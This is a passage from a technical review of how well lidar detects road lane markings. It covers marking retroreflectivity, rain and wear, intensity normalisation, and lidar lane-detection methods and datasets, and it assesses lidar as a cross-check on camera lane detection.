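These scores are less impressive as support for using lidar as a cross-check, because a frame counted as a failure only if the software found no line or placed it more than 1.5 m from its surveyed position. The lidar's average error was 0.76 m, part of which came from uncertainty about the car's own position. The Dirty Road Patch attack counted as successful on a highway once it had pushed the car 0.735 m sideways, so a comparison with errors this large could miss it. The lidar also failed where other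 retroreflective objects passed the intensity threshold.

The team did not score the conventional lines in the lidar data. *High Performance Pavement Markings Enhancing Human, Camera and LiDAR Detection*, by Tshabangu and Nuyttens, reports some of the missing measurements from the same test site. Two lidars scanned tape at the sides of the lane and conventional paint in the centre. The tape returned stronger signals and remained detectable farther away. Tshabangu and Nuyttens both work for 3M, which took part in the research.

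### Yellow and orange lines

Lidar intensity seems to vary little with the colour of a road marking. SWARCO's *Orange Markings* (2021) reports a wind-tunnel test of white, yellow and orange markings. The highest R_L values were 380 for white, 355 for yellow and 152 for orange, yet the lidar intensity of orange reached 64%, slightly above the 57% for white. R_L is weighted to the human eye's sensitivity, so it falls when orange pigment absorbs blue and green light, which the laser does not use. SWARCO attributes the result partly to the pigment and describes further tests to explain it.

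*Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) offers some support from outside the marking industry. It examines lidar glare, the stray signal that a very strong return spreads into neighbouring pixels. The researchers tried yellow, red, orange and white retroreflectors and found that colour had a negligible effect. However, they did not test road markings, and they saw so little difference between colours that they did not run a systematic comparison.

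This helps lidar to detect coloured lines but makes it hard to tell their colours apart. German motorway work zones use yellow tape for temporary lanes. If the old white lines are still on the road, a lidar could register two sets of bright lines, and their intensity would not show which set applies. Biermeier and colleagues recorded four such yellow lines but analysed them only in the camera images.

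### Water on the line

In the broadest weather test, SWARCO and ZKW Group, a maker of vehicle lighting, exposed eight marking systems to wind, fog, rain and glare in a climatic wind tunnel in Vienna. SWARCO's *High-Quality Road Markings Yield Higher Visibility for Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) gives their R_L as 59 to 648 when dry and 35 to 120 when wet. It lists ten lidars, but SWARCO's *Automated Mobility* and the trade magazine Global Highways both list eight. Global Highways also reports three cameras and 24 simulated weather conditions. The measurements in SWARCO's *Sensors to Detect Markings* used a distance of 16 m and an angle of 6.4°, which corresponds to a sensor about 1.8 m above the road.

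Glare and ambient light had no significant effect on the lidars. Wet conditions reduced lidar detection by up to 96%, but this figure does not separate the effect of water on the line from that of drops in the air. Zhao and colleagues, citing the published paper by Burghardt and colleagues, report that markings with equal R_L gave essentially the same lidar response regardless of material.

Biermeier and colleagues report contrast values for motorway sections they drove on a dry night and again on a night with light rain of about 1 mm per hour, after an earlier shower had soaked the surface. The table converts their mean contrasts into the ratio of the line's brightness to the road's.

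| Type of line | Sensor | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Lidar | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Flat | Camera | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Structured | Lidar | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Structured | Camera | 5.9 | 5.0 |

A damp road caused no such loss. In daylight, the flat lines were 4.3 times as bright to the lidar as the road, whether the road was dry or damp.

Even the 1.7 and 1.8 are probably too high. To separate paint from road in the lidar data, Biermeier and colleagues took a strip twice as wide as each line, split its points at the median intensity, and counted the brighter half as marking and the darker half as road. This produces some contrast even where no line is visible, because noise alone makes some points brighter than others. One of the sprayed lines, with an R_L of 38, was 1.2 times as bright as the road when dry and 2.0 times as bright in the rain. Water is unlikely to have increased its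 contrast, so the 2.0 looks like noise.

R_L measured on dry lines was also a poor predictor of which lines would show up in the rain, explaining 1% of the variation in wet lidar contrast among flat lines and 7% among structured ones. The team suggests that R_L measured on a wet surface might do better. One of the four authors works for a marking manufacturer.

Two tests wetted markings without rain, and their results seem at first to conflict. Tshabangu and Nuyttens report that in Dresden, markings with beads of refractive index 1.7 returned near-infrared light only when dry, while those with a mixture of 1.9 and 2.4 beads also returned it under water. This fits the calculation that low-index beads lose nearly all their focusing power in water. At St. Valentin, SWARCO and ZKW repeatedly flooded a pedestrian crossing at night. Half of it was a plain marking with standard beads, and the other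 half was a structured marking with SWARCO's premium beads, which have only a slightly higher index. According to SWARCO's account, published by ERTICO, the lidars sometimes failed to detect the plain half but always detected the structured half.

Drainage could explain why the two results differ. Water runs off the raised parts of a structured marking, so the beads there sit above the water film and reflect light as they do when dry, which fully submerged beads cannot do. In continuous rain the film keeps re-forming, which may be why structure helped the lidar so little on the motorway. Each company's test also favoured its own product, and neither account includes the contrast figures needed for a direct comparison.

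### Rain in the air

Falling drops scatter and absorb part of the beam, which lowers the atmospheric factor η_atm in the range equation. That factor multiplies the returns from paint and asphalt alike, so the ratio between them should stay the same until the weaker returns become too faint to register. Drops can also reflect light back to the sensor and create false points. A water film on the road lowers the paint-to-asphalt ratio because it stops the beads in the paint from retroreflecting.

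The motorway rain was light enough that most of the lost contrast probably came from the wet surface. Heavier rain could also leave fewer lidar points on the line, but none of the results above isolates that effect. SWARCO's test of different beads on one plastic included light rain and snowfall, and the premium beads kept their lead of 50% to 100% throughout. But the test compared two markings with each other, and both could still have been hard to distinguish from the road.

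*Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles* reports a camera experiment with white lines and artificial rain that separates the effect of a wet surface from that of falling rain. At night, the camera system recognised lines with R_L values of 142 and 104 about 90% of the time, whether the surface was dry or wet. In rain of 20 mm per hour, recognition dropped to 70% for the brighter line and 50% for the dimmer one. Above 40 mm per hour, it fell below 50% and 30% respectively. In daylight, it stayed at 100% even at 40 mm per hour.

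Drops in the air impaired that camera more than water on the road did. The opposite may well be true of lidar, since surface water alone was enough to hide a marking in Dresden and at St. Valentin. On a wet road in daylight, a camera can therefore detect a real line clearly even when it doesn't show up in lidar intensity.

A Japanese track test often cited in this context also used only a camera. Hashimoto and Takinami, of the research institute AIST, laid ten different 80 m markings side by side in Tsukuba. 3M's *Enhancing Road Safety* summarises the results. By day, the camera detected all ten in sun and rain. On clear nights with high beams, it detected most of them, but not the two tapes with the smallest reflective areas. On rainy nights, it consistently detected only four: two all-weather thermoplastics with large or extra reflective elements, and two durable tapes. It did not consistently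 detect a third all-weather thermoplastic.

Based on these results, 3M recommends a wet retroreflectivity of at least 295 mcd/m²/lx with low beams, or 200 with high beams. All eight systems in the Vienna wind tunnel were well below both thresholds, at 35 to 120. The thresholds apply to one camera and its software, and 3M has a commercial interest in them because it sells wet-reflective tape. The test did not produce an equivalent threshold for lidar, and a camera threshold cannot be used in its place.

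### The comparison the tests left out

The Austrian team tested three stripes of each kind on one dry track with one lidar. This is enough to show that a better-beaded line can return more light to that lidar, but not how often real lines fall below a detection threshold across different road surfaces, line ages and sensors. The team calls for tests with other lidars, in rain and snow, and with yellow and orange lines.

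A more serious gap for attack detection is that these lidar tests compared road markings only with each other or with bare road. None measured a plain white sticker, a printed patch or fresh white paint without beads. The tests can therefore help estimate how often lidar confirms a genuine line, but not how often it would wrongly confirm a false one.

A test track at Satory, near Versailles, had markings suitable for a controlled lidar test. Tshabangu and Nuyttens describe seven, including white paint with beads, white paint without beads and black masking tape, also without beads. The camera detected the beadless white paint on dry days. It usually missed the black tape, as intended, but when the car faced a low sun, the glossy tape shone and the camera detected it as a real line. The test vehicle also carried lidar, but the team used it only to remove obstacles from the camera images and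 collected no lidar data on the markings.

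## Measurements on roads in use: wear, ploughing and uneven sensor readings

Lines on public roads vary far more in age and condition than stripes on a test track. Researchers at Purdue University have surveyed hundreds of kilometres of them in Indiana, mainly to find out whether lidar could replace slower methods of measuring R_L. Together with a three-year study in Michigan, their surveys indicate roughly how weak the lidar return from a real line can become, and how much of the variation in readings comes from the sensor.

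### Lidar against a retroreflectometer

For *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Markings* (2021), Mahlberg, Cheng and colleagues drove two vehicles along 70 miles (113 km) of US-41 and US-52 in rural Indiana. One carried four Velodyne lidars, and the other carried a mobile retroreflectometer, which measures the R_L of one line at a time. The team averaged both sets of readings over stretches of 0.01 mile (16 m) and fitted a straight line to the averages.

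The fit explained 75% of the variation on the right edge line and 50% on the dashed centre line. Excluding US-52, where crack sealant partly covered the markings, raised these figures to 87% and 63%. The fit may have been weaker on the centre line because the two vehicles' recorded positions did not match exactly, which matters more on a line with gaps.

The retroreflectometer also took infrared readings, which should match lidar readings better. Using them made almost no difference to the fit, which on US-41 explained 86% of the variation on the edge line and 66% on the centre line. Wavelength therefore seems to account for little of the scatter, at least on white lines.

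Brinster, Hodaei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mobile LiDAR Intensity Data for Inventorying Durable Tape Pavement Markings*, pooled 26 data sets from 528 lane miles (850 km) of dry road. Lidar intensity correlated strongly with R_L (0.86), but predictions of R_L were typically off by about 250 mcd/m²/lx. Indiana's minimum for new white paint is also 250, so an error of that size could hide the difference between a fresh line and one with no beads left. Tape probably causes much of the error, since its readings are the highest and scatter the most. An earlier comparison by Che and colleagues, which Mahlberg and colleagues cite, had an error of only 37 mcd/m²/lx against a handheld instrument.

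Brinster recommends lidar for screening a road network but not for enforcing contracts, because the relevant measurement standard gives no guidelines for lidar intensity.

These correlations also provide little evidence about the faintest lines. Mahlberg and colleagues' software kept only the brightest 5% of points in each block of road before searching for markings, so most of the intensities come from lines that already stood out in the lidar data.

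### The beads go before the paint

Most of the glass beads in a painted line sit at its surface. A snowplough blade scrapes that layer off and can leave the coloured material underneath. The line then still looks white or yellow to a camera by day, but it has lost the retroreflection that made it bright to a lidar. According to Brinster and colleagues, ordinary paint and beads typically last only one season where ploughs run regularly.

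Longer-lasting materials exist but are expensive. Indiana pays $1,425 per mile for a white painted line and $30,150 for one made of tape. The state maintains more than 29,000 lane miles of highway but has only about 4,700 lane miles of tape, epoxy and thermoplastic markings, so most of its lines are presumably still paint.

A new line can also be dim. On one road in West Lafayette, Brinster and colleagues found fresh thermoplastic whose beads were set too shallow to reflect light back properly. A plough had apparently already scraped one edge of the line.

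Park, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Degradation of Pavement Marking Detectability for Mobile LiDAR Sensing Technology*, measured the loss from year to year. Between 2018 and 2020 they made 210 drives along US-23 in Michigan in a Honda Accord with a low-cost, eight-beam lidar on its roof. On the sensor's scale of 0 to 255, dry road without markings read 0 to 30 and lines generally read 30 to 50. The team gave each line a detectability score:

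D = 0.5 · Σ (V − 29) · F_V, summed over V from 30 to 50

V is an intensity value and F_V is the share of points that have it. A score of 5 means the points on the line were about 10 units above 29 on average. A score near 0 means the line was barely distinguishable from the road in the lidar data.

The table shows how much the score fell for two solid-line materials, polyurea and a thermoplastic blend called HPS-8. All four lines had extra elements meant to reflect light in the wet. Two were recessed in a shallow groove, where a plough blade should pass over them.

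| Line | Loss in first year | Loss in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Polyurea, recessed | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Polyurea, on the surface | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| HPS-8, recessed | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| HPS-8, on the surface | 1.14 | 1.02 |

The groove roughly halved the loss for polyurea but made no clear difference for HPS-8. Park and colleagues conclude that recessing preserves markings for lidar, but these figures support that for only one of the two materials. The 2020 values also come from only a few drives.

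Tape did best, scoring about 5.0 in all three years. The score for a recessed HPS-8 line without the wet-weather elements fell from 3.59 to 1.73 in two years. If the line kept losing brightness at that rate, its score would fall within the road's own range about two years later.

When the road was fully wet, the team could not separate any line from the pavement in the lidar data, although the lines were still clearly visible to the eye.

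### Lines that crews covered or only partly removed

Old lines can remain on a road after crews have painted over them or tried to remove them. Little evidence exists on how these lines appear in lidar data, and the best of it comes from a bike path in West Lafayette where someone had painted over part of the tape markings. The markings all looked dull in photographs taken without a flash, but only the uncovered edges shone in those taken with one.

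Brinster and colleagues scanned the same markings with a lidar. White tape laid six years earlier gave a reading of 100 where it was bare and 54 where paint covered it. Yellow tape gave 111 bare and 30 covered. The reading of 54 is still close to what Purdue's survey lidars record from ordinary highway lines, so a covered line could still register as a line.

Leftover paint also seems to show up in the measurements. On Interstate 74, crews had laid new tape at several places where the road changes from asphalt to concrete, without fully removing the old paint. The average marking intensity dropped at those places, and Brinster and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixture of paint and tape. That explanation can be right only if their software counted some of the old paint as marking.

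None of these surveys covers lines hidden under black paint or black tape. An opaque coating should stop the laser before it reaches the beads, but a coating that looks black is not necessarily dark in the near-infrared.

### Asphalt, concrete and the choice of sensor

How well a line stands out also depends on the road beneath it. Cheng, Lin and Habib (2022), in *Generalized LiDAR Intensity Normalization and Its Positive Impact*, compared four lidar models on two Purdue survey vehicles. The table gives the average raw intensities on a scale of 0 to 255.

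| Lidar | Asphalt | Line on asphalt | Concrete | Line on concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne HDL-32E | 11 | 69 | 21 | 58 |
| Velodyne VLP-16 Hi-Res | 5 | 56 | 6 | 46 |
| Riegl VUX-1HA | 105 | 160 | 129 | 158 |
| Z+F Profiler 9012 | 48 | 231 | 54 | 234 |

Concrete is paler than asphalt and returns more light, so lines stand out less on it. With the HDL-32E, the intensity measured from a line was about six times that of asphalt but less than three times that of concrete.

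Readings differ even more between sensors. The Riegl's reading for bare asphalt is higher than either Velodyne's reading for a painted line, so a threshold that works for the Riegl won't work for either Velodyne, or the reverse.

### How normalisation makes the readings agree

Intensity readings differ even between the lasers of a single sensor. The HDL-32E has 32 lasers, each with its own strength and sensitivity, and their beams hit the road at different distances and angles. One laser may read 30 on a patch of concrete where the others read 18.

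Intensity normalisation adjusts the readings so that all the beams give similar values for the same surface. It needs no target of known reflectance, so its output is not calibrated reflectivity. Cheng, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *LiDAR-based Lane Marking Extraction through Intensity Thresholding and Deep Learning Approaches*, do it as follows:

1. Take a short stretch of surveyed road. The team used 155 to 190 m of concrete.
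2. Divide it into small square cells, 12 to 30 cm wide, and list the intensity and beam number of every point in each cell.
3. For each beam b and each intensity i, find all the cells where beam b recorded i. Average the intensities that the other beams recorded in those cells.
4. Store that average in a lookup table as the corrected value for the pair (b, i).
5. Replace every reading in the full survey with its value from the table.

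In the example above, every reading of 30 from the odd beam would become 18. The team built a separate table for each sensor and each survey because driving speed and scanning pattern change the spacing of the points.

The software then looked for the lines by keeping the brightest 5% of points and discarding any of these that did not form a plausible marking. The table compares the results with and without normalisation. The first two rows come from Cheng, Patel and colleagues, and the last two from similar software that Cheng, Lin and Habib tested on US-41 and US-52. Recall is the share of the real marking that the software found.

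| Data | Precision, raw → normalised | Recall, raw → normalised | F1 score, raw → normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 83.8% → 81.1% | 68.3% → 78.5% | 72.9% → 77.9% |
| Concrete | 84.4% → 87.1% | 57.9% → 69.7% | 65.9% → 76.0% |
| Vehicle with four Velodynes | 90.3% → 97.7% | 91.0% → 95.2% | 90.5% → 96.3% |
| Vehicle with Riegl and Z+F | 92.7% → 95.7% | 66.7% → 90.5% | 76.7% → 92.6% |

Cheng, Patel and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to reduce false markings on concrete, but most of the gain in their figures is in recall. The 5% limit is a likely reason, because when an over-sensitive beam fills it with bright readings from concrete, real paint recorded by the other beams is excluded.

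Normalisation is less reliable at making software trained on one vehicle's data work on another's. Cheng, Lin and Habib trained a neural network on data from the Riegl and Z+F vehicle and tested it on data from the Velodyne vehicle. Its F1 score was below 0.1% with raw intensity and 86.2% after normalisation. When they trained on the Velodyne data and tested on the Riegl and Z+F data, the score after normalisation was only 5.3%, possibly because the Velodyne data are noisier.

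The corrected values for roads and lines are also close together. For the HDL-32E, roads averaged 74 and lines 84 to 85. Cheng reports that normalised readings from two survey vehicles agreed to within 3.1 to 3.8 units, about a third of that gap.

### Would a line at the legal minimum stand out?

The United States had no numerical minimum for the R_L of road markings until the Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022). The rule requires road agencies to use a method designed to keep lane, centre and edge lines at or above 50 mcd/m²/lx where the speed limit is 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. It recommends at least 100 mcd/m²/lx where the limit is 70 mph (113 km/h) or more. Brinster and colleagues cite the same values from the 2023 edition of the national manual on road signs and markings.

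The rule allows some lines to fall below those numbers. Agencies had until September 2026 to adopt a method, but they have no deadline for replacing lines that fall short. They may leave out roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day and markings that street lighting makes visible enough. A line may also drop below the minimum after snow clearing, as long as the agency resumes maintenance within a reasonable time.

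The Federal Highway Administration based these levels on what older drivers need to see at night. It expects better markings to help driver-assistance systems too, but it did not set a level for those systems. A trade association for road-safety companies asked for a minimum of 175. Highway officials had objected to an earlier proposal of 250 for some two-lane roads, a level they considered impossible to maintain with existing materials.

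A line with an R_L of 50 would be 1.7 to 5 times as bright as the road, by the rough conversion from R_L to lidar reflectivity. But in the German motorway measurements, sprayed lines with an R_L of about 40 barely stood out in the lidar data, while tape with an R_L of 111 or more clearly did.

A line at 100 should therefore usually show up on dry asphalt. A line at 50 is still legal but may not show up, especially on concrete.

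### From a survey to a single pass

The Purdue surveys collect far more data than a car has when locating its lane. Their vehicles combine several lidars with precise satellite and inertial positioning, and they scan each piece of line from close by as they pass. The points are about 3 cm apart on average. A driver-assistance lidar may get a single point per scan on a dash 30 m ahead.

Averaging hides much of the remaining variation. Mahlberg and colleagues compared 16-metre averages, and Brinster and colleagues separated tape from paint using half-mile (800 m) averages. Neither result gives the chance that a single dash will be bright enough.

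Cheng, Lin and Habib's line-finding software took about 450 seconds to process data from a mile of road, which the survey vehicle covered in about 65 seconds. Their neural networks took about 25 seconds but were less accurate.

The Michigan car is closer to what a driver-assistance system would use, but a person selected a starting point on each line and the software followed the line from there. Park and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of bare-road points exceeded their threshold, which had a negligible effect on the scores because they measured only a narrow strip around each line.

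Those points would be a bigger problem for a system that searches the whole lane. A solid line 15 cm wide covers about 4% of a lane 3.7 m wide. If every point on the line and 1% of the points on bare road exceeded the threshold, about one bright point in five would come from bare road.

Software can reject such points if they do not line up, but eight beams give it few scan lines to compare. If the beams were spread evenly over the sensor's 20° field of view, they would be about 2.9° apart. With the sensor on a roof 1.5 m high, the scan line 20 m ahead would have its nearest neighbours at about 12 m and 60 m, so a 3 m dash could easily fall between scan lines.

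## Lane detection from lidar: datasets, methods and scores

To check a camera, a car needs software that finds lane lines in lidar data without a person choosing where to start. Older programs set a threshold on intensity and fit lines to the points above it. Newer ones use neural networks trained on labelled scans. The networks do much better in traffic, partly because they can draw a line through places where the laser hit no paint. Filling in these gaps helps a car steer, but it makes the detected line weaker evidence of paint.

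### Finding lines with a threshold

Certad and colleagues built a typical threshold method for a 64-beam Ouster lidar. It processes one scan at a time:

1. Keep the 30 lowest beams and a band of heights 1 m deep around the road surface. This removes most buildings, trees and traffic signs.
2. Find the road plane with RANSAC, an algorithm that fits a plane to a few random points, counts how many other points lie near it, and repeats this to find the plane with the most support. Keep the points within 30 cm of that plane.
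3. Remove kerbs and pavements. Start from one point and keep adding neighbours while the tilt of the surface changes by less than 2° from one to the next. The edge of a kerb stops the growth.
4. Choose a reflectivity threshold for each beam and keep the points at or above it.
5. Fit up to ten straight lines to those points, again with RANSAC, and drop any line with too few points.

The threshold in step 4 comes from Otsu's method, a standard way to split an image into light and dark parts. The software counts how many of a beam's points have each reflectivity value. It then tries one threshold t after another and calculates:

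σ_b²(t) = ω_R(t) · ω_M(t) · [μ_R(t) − μ_M(t)]²

Here ω_R and ω_M are the shares of points below and above the threshold, and μ_R and μ_M are the average reflectivities of those groups. The best threshold maximises σ_b². The squared term favours a wide gap in reflectivity between road and marking, and the two shares stop the method from singling out one or two extreme points.

This threshold adapts to each beam and each road surface, so nobody has to set it by hand for asphalt or concrete. But Otsu's method returns a threshold for any set of points, even on a road with no markings, where it would separate paler asphalt from darker asphalt. Certad and colleagues limit this error by searching only well above the beam's average reflectivity. The line fitting should reject most of the remaining errors, because pale patches of asphalt rarely line up. A straight strip only moderately brighter than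 the road could pass both steps, especially with no beaded paint nearby to raise the threshold.

The team tested the method on 200 random frames recorded at 60 km/h on the St. Valentin test track and 200 recorded at 100 km/h on motorways near Linz and Bonn. With calibrated reflectivity, F1 was between 93.7% and 96.2% in all four combinations of place and lighting. One of these was a drive into a low sun, which made the lines hard to find in the camera image.

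These scores are calculated per lidar point rather than per line, and a dashed line contributes few points. Recall on the motorway near Linz was therefore still 89%, even though the method tended to miss the dashed centre line. Missing that line would affect a car that needs both edges of its lane more than it affects the score.

### Networks that use the whole scene

In *K-Lane*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2021) tried a simpler threshold method on Korean city streets and highways, using the same model of lidar as Certad and colleagues. The threshold method had an F1 score of only 26.4%, while Paek and colleagues' neural network, LLDN-GFC, scored 82.1% on the same data.

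K-Lane's labels are complete lane lines, including stretches hidden behind other vehicles, and the score counts every grid cell along them. Where a lorry blocks the laser, a method that keeps only bright points has few points from which to detect the line. The drop from about 95% to 26.4% therefore does not mean that thresholds fail on Korean roads.

LLDN-GFC projects the lidar points onto a bird's-eye-view grid, where each cell holds a height, intensity and reflectivity value. A convolutional network, which combines each cell with its close neighbours, reduces the grid to an eighth of its original resolution in each direction. LLDN-GFC then divides the result into patches and uses a transformer to compare each patch with all the others. For each cell, it outputs the probability that a lane line runs through the cell and which line that is, counted from the car's own lane.

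Comparing distant patches helps because lane lines are thin, long and roughly parallel, so the position of one helps predict the position of the next. Networks that only combined nearby cells reached about 78%. The difference was larger in heavy traffic. With four to six lane lines at least partly blocked, LLDN-GFC scored 75.9%, compared with 69.3% for the best convolutional network in the main comparison and 16.7% for the threshold method. However, only 374 of the 15,382 frames had this many blocked lines.

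The network processed 11.6 scans per second on a desktop graphics card, just enough for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

A bird's-eye-view grid merges all the points in a cell and so loses some of their exact positions. *Advancements in 3D Lane Detection Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhao, Heng and colleagues, 2023) presents LiLaDet, a network designed to recover that detail. One half of LiLaDet works much like LLDN-GFC and proposes points on lane lines, each with a height. The other half sorts the original points into boxes of 10 × 10 × 20 cm and extracts features from them in three dimensions. For each proposed point, LiLaDet looks up the nearest features at three scales and uses them to adjust the point's position.

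LiLaDet also gives each proposed point a confidence score, because turn arrows have about the same intensity as lane lines and the first half of the network confused the two. During training, a proposed point counted as correct if it lay within 0.5 m of a labelled lane line.

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection*, went back to a simpler design. Their SimpleLidarLane uses a neural network for only one of its steps:

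1. Project the points onto a grid that covers 40 m ahead and 15 m to either side, in cells of 5 cm.
2. Classify each cell as background, white line or yellow line with a U-Net, a network that condenses an image and then expands it back to full size.
3. Rescale the two axes of the grid to help separate neighbouring lines, and group the line cells with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins cells lying close together.
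4. Fit a line to each group with RANSAC.

When SimpleLidarLane makes a mistake, an engineer can check whether the network misclassified cells, the grouping merged two lines or the fit went wrong. Being able to inspect each step would also be useful in a cross-check, because the cells from step 2 show where the network found paint before step 4 joins them into a continuous line.

### Four public datasets

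Researchers had collected lidar lane data before K-Lane but kept it private. The table compares K-Lane with three later or larger public collections. The dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company, covers many tasks besides lane detection.

| Dataset | Labelled lidar frames | Beams | Light and weather | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lane | 15,382 | 64 | Day and night; no weather categories | Lines on a bird's-eye-view grid |
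| LiSV-3DLane | 20,025 | 128 | Day, dusk and night; sun, cloud and rain | Lines in three dimensions |
| Pandar128 | About 34,830 | 128 | 22 sunny drives, 2 cloudy, 5 rainy | Classified points, and lines in three dimensions |
| Waymo | 29,667 | 64 | Day and night; rain, snow and fog | Classified points, with lane markers as one class |

The number of frames in a dataset is a poor measure of its variety. Pandar128 consists of 29 one-minute drives in Germany, 24 of them on highways. Its lidar scans 20 times a second, so consecutive frames show almost the same piece of road. LiSV-3DLane has fewer frames, but they come from 1,003 separate sequences.

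Beránek and colleagues make some mistakes about the other datasets. They call Pandar128 the first lane dataset recorded with a 128-beam lidar and list LiSV-3DLane as having 64 beams, but Zhao, Heng and colleagues had reported using a 128-beam Velodyne two years earlier. Beránek and colleagues' list also omits LiSV-3DLane's rainy drives and says K-Lane includes rain and fog, which are not among K-Lane's own categories. The weather entry for Waymo in the table above comes from the same list, so it may also be unreliable.

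They also credit Waymo with 230,000 frames labelled by class, but that is roughly the number labelled for object detection and tracking, according to *Lidar Upsampling with Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2023). *Instance-aware 3D Semantic Segmentation powered by Shape Generators and Classifiers* (2023) reports 23,691 training frames and 5,976 validation frames with a class for each point. Pandar128 has more frames than that, so the correction works in its favour.

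*Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) lists 22 classes for Waymo's data, with separate classes for lane markers, road and kerb. The data include the intensity of each return, so researchers could use them to measure how much real markings differ in intensity from the road.

OpenLane, another set of labels for Waymo's recordings, is much larger. *M$^2$-3DLaneNet* (2022), a paper on a camera-lidar detector, reports that OpenLane has 200,000 frames and 880,000 lane lines, all in the car's front view. One of its 14 line categories is the kerbside. A detector trained on all of them learns to detect kerbs as lane boundaries, so its output alone would not confirm that a boundary is painted.

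### Whether the annotators used camera images

K-Lane's annotators labelled the lidar data with software that also displayed the matching camera image to make the task easier. The software projected the lidar points onto a bird's-eye-view grid and applied an intensity threshold to bring out likely lane points. The annotators then drew each lane line one cell wide.

Labels made this way could be wrong in two ways. If a worn line no longer shows up in lidar intensity, the annotator may leave it out. The network is then not penalized for missing the line, and its measured recall is too high. Or the annotator may see the worn line in the photograph and draw it anyway, which trains the network to use other clues to report a line that the lidar barely detected. Paek and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

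For LiSV-3DLane, trained annotators marked a sparse set of points along each lane line, and software filled in the rest. The software first corrected the height of any marked point more than 1 cm from the local road plane. It then linked the points, searched near the links for unlabelled points that were both bright and level with the road, and drew a smooth curve through the result. The points had to be level with the road because kerbs and shrubs can be as bright as paint. The car carried seven cameras synchronised with the lidar, but the description of the labelling does not mention their images.

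Pandar128's annotators had to label white and yellow lines separately. They probably used the camera images to tell them apart, because lidar intensity hardly distinguishes the colours of road markings, as SWARCO's wind-tunnel test indicated. Unlike K-Lane's annotators, they were told to leave out any line they could not see, which ties Pandar128's labels more closely to markings that returned light.

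The origin of Waymo's lane-marker labels is less clear. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the original paper, describes people labelling the lidar and camera data separately for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but not for lane markers. Labelling lane markers this way would be ideal for testing two independent detectors.

Where annotators used both sensors, errors in the labels can also make a camera detector and a lidar detector trained on them fail together.

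### What the scores measure

All the scores below are F1 scores, but they count different things as correct.

| Method | Test data | What counts as correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certad threshold method | Test track and motorways | A bright point on a real marking | 95.5% |
| K-Lane threshold method | K-Lane | A grid cell at most one cell from a labelled line | 26.4% |
| LLDN-GFC | K-Lane | A grid cell at most one cell from a labelled line | 82.1% |
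| LLDN-GFC | K-Lane | A whole line that matches a labelled line | 77.2% |
| LiLaDet | K-Lane | A whole line that matches a labelled line | 79.4% |
| LiLaDet | LiSV-3DLane, front view | A whole line that matches a labelled line | 74.2% |
| SimpleLidarLane | Pandar128 | A point on a line, less than 0.2 m off sideways | 84.9% |

LLDN-GFC appears in two rows with the same dataset, and its scores differ by five points. The lower score comes from Zhao, Heng and colleagues, who matched whole lines and used only half of the original test frames. Differences of a few points between rows with different criteria therefore mean very little.

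On LiSV-3DLane, LiLaDet had a recall of 85.2% but a precision of only 65.8%. It found most of the labelled lines, but about a third of the lines it reported matched no label. Some of these may be real markings that the annotators left out, or real lines reported in slightly the wrong place. Even so, a cross-check that accepted every line LiLaDet reported would often confirm lines that are not there. LLDN-GFC had the same precision on this dataset.

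LiLaDet's points were on average about 0.16 m from the labels, compared with 0.23 m for LLDN-GFC. Both errors are well below the 0.76 m average error in the Dresden tape test, and below the 0.285 m and 0.735 m shifts that counted as successful attacks in the Dirty Road Patch study. If the errors are similar on other roads, a lidar detector could be accurate enough to show that the lane a camera detects curves away from the real one.

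Zhao, Heng and colleagues also tested three camera-based detectors on LiSV-3DLane, and the best reached 42.2%. This score is not a fair measure of how well a camera detects paint, because it required the correct position in three dimensions, which a lidar measures directly and a single camera has to estimate.

The score for SimpleLidarLane is the easiest to relate to steering. At each labelled point, the software takes the distance ahead, x_j, reads off the sideways position of the predicted line there, and compares it with the label y_j:

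δ_j = |y_pred(x_j) − y_j|

The point counts as found if δ_j is less than 0.2 m, and as missed if δ_j is larger or the predicted line does not reach that far. The software then repeats the comparison from the predicted line to the label to find predicted points with no labelled line beside them.

Five of the six test drives scored between 0.84 and 0.93, and the sixth scored 0.59. The results table gives an average of 0.8486, which matches the six scores, but the text of the paper gives 80.95%. That is the average for a different measure in the next column, so the text probably repeats the wrong number.

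For a safety check, performance on the worst drive matters more than average performance. Beránek and colleagues report that their network did well on orderly highways but worse in complicated settings, such as the transition from city street to highway. They say other difficult cases include worn or missing markings and sparse lidar returns in rain.

According to the paper, SimpleLidarLane reconstructs lines reliably up to 40 m ahead, or 25 m in bad weather. The grid ends at 40 m, so the actual limit in good weather could be farther away. A car at 100 km/h covers 25 m in 0.9 seconds, about as long as the Dirty Road Patch took to push a car out of its lane.

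None of the three networks has a separate F1 score for rain. This gap matters because water removed most of the contrast between paint and road in the German motorway measurements.

Darkness barely affected LLDN-GFC, which scored 82.2% by day and 82.0% at night. Paek and colleagues contrast this with three camera detectors whose scores fell by 19% to 22% from day to night on a different dataset. The comparison is loose, but lidar supplies its own light, so its scores should hold steady in the dark.

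### Turning lidar intensity into a camera-like image

Two papers from a group at the University of Macau compare the sensors more directly by giving lidar intensity to a detector designed for camera images. The group uses a Livox MID-360, a cheap lidar whose beam follows a different path on every scan. A single scan leaves large gaps, but when the sensor stands still, successive scans gradually cover the whole scene.

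In *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to fill the gaps in sparse lidar intensity images. They combined 500 scans from a parked robot into a dense intensity image and trained the network to produce that image from only a few scans. During training, they randomly shifted and rotated the scans to imitate the alignment errors of a moving robot. In use, the network receives five successive scans, aligned using an estimate of the robot's motion.

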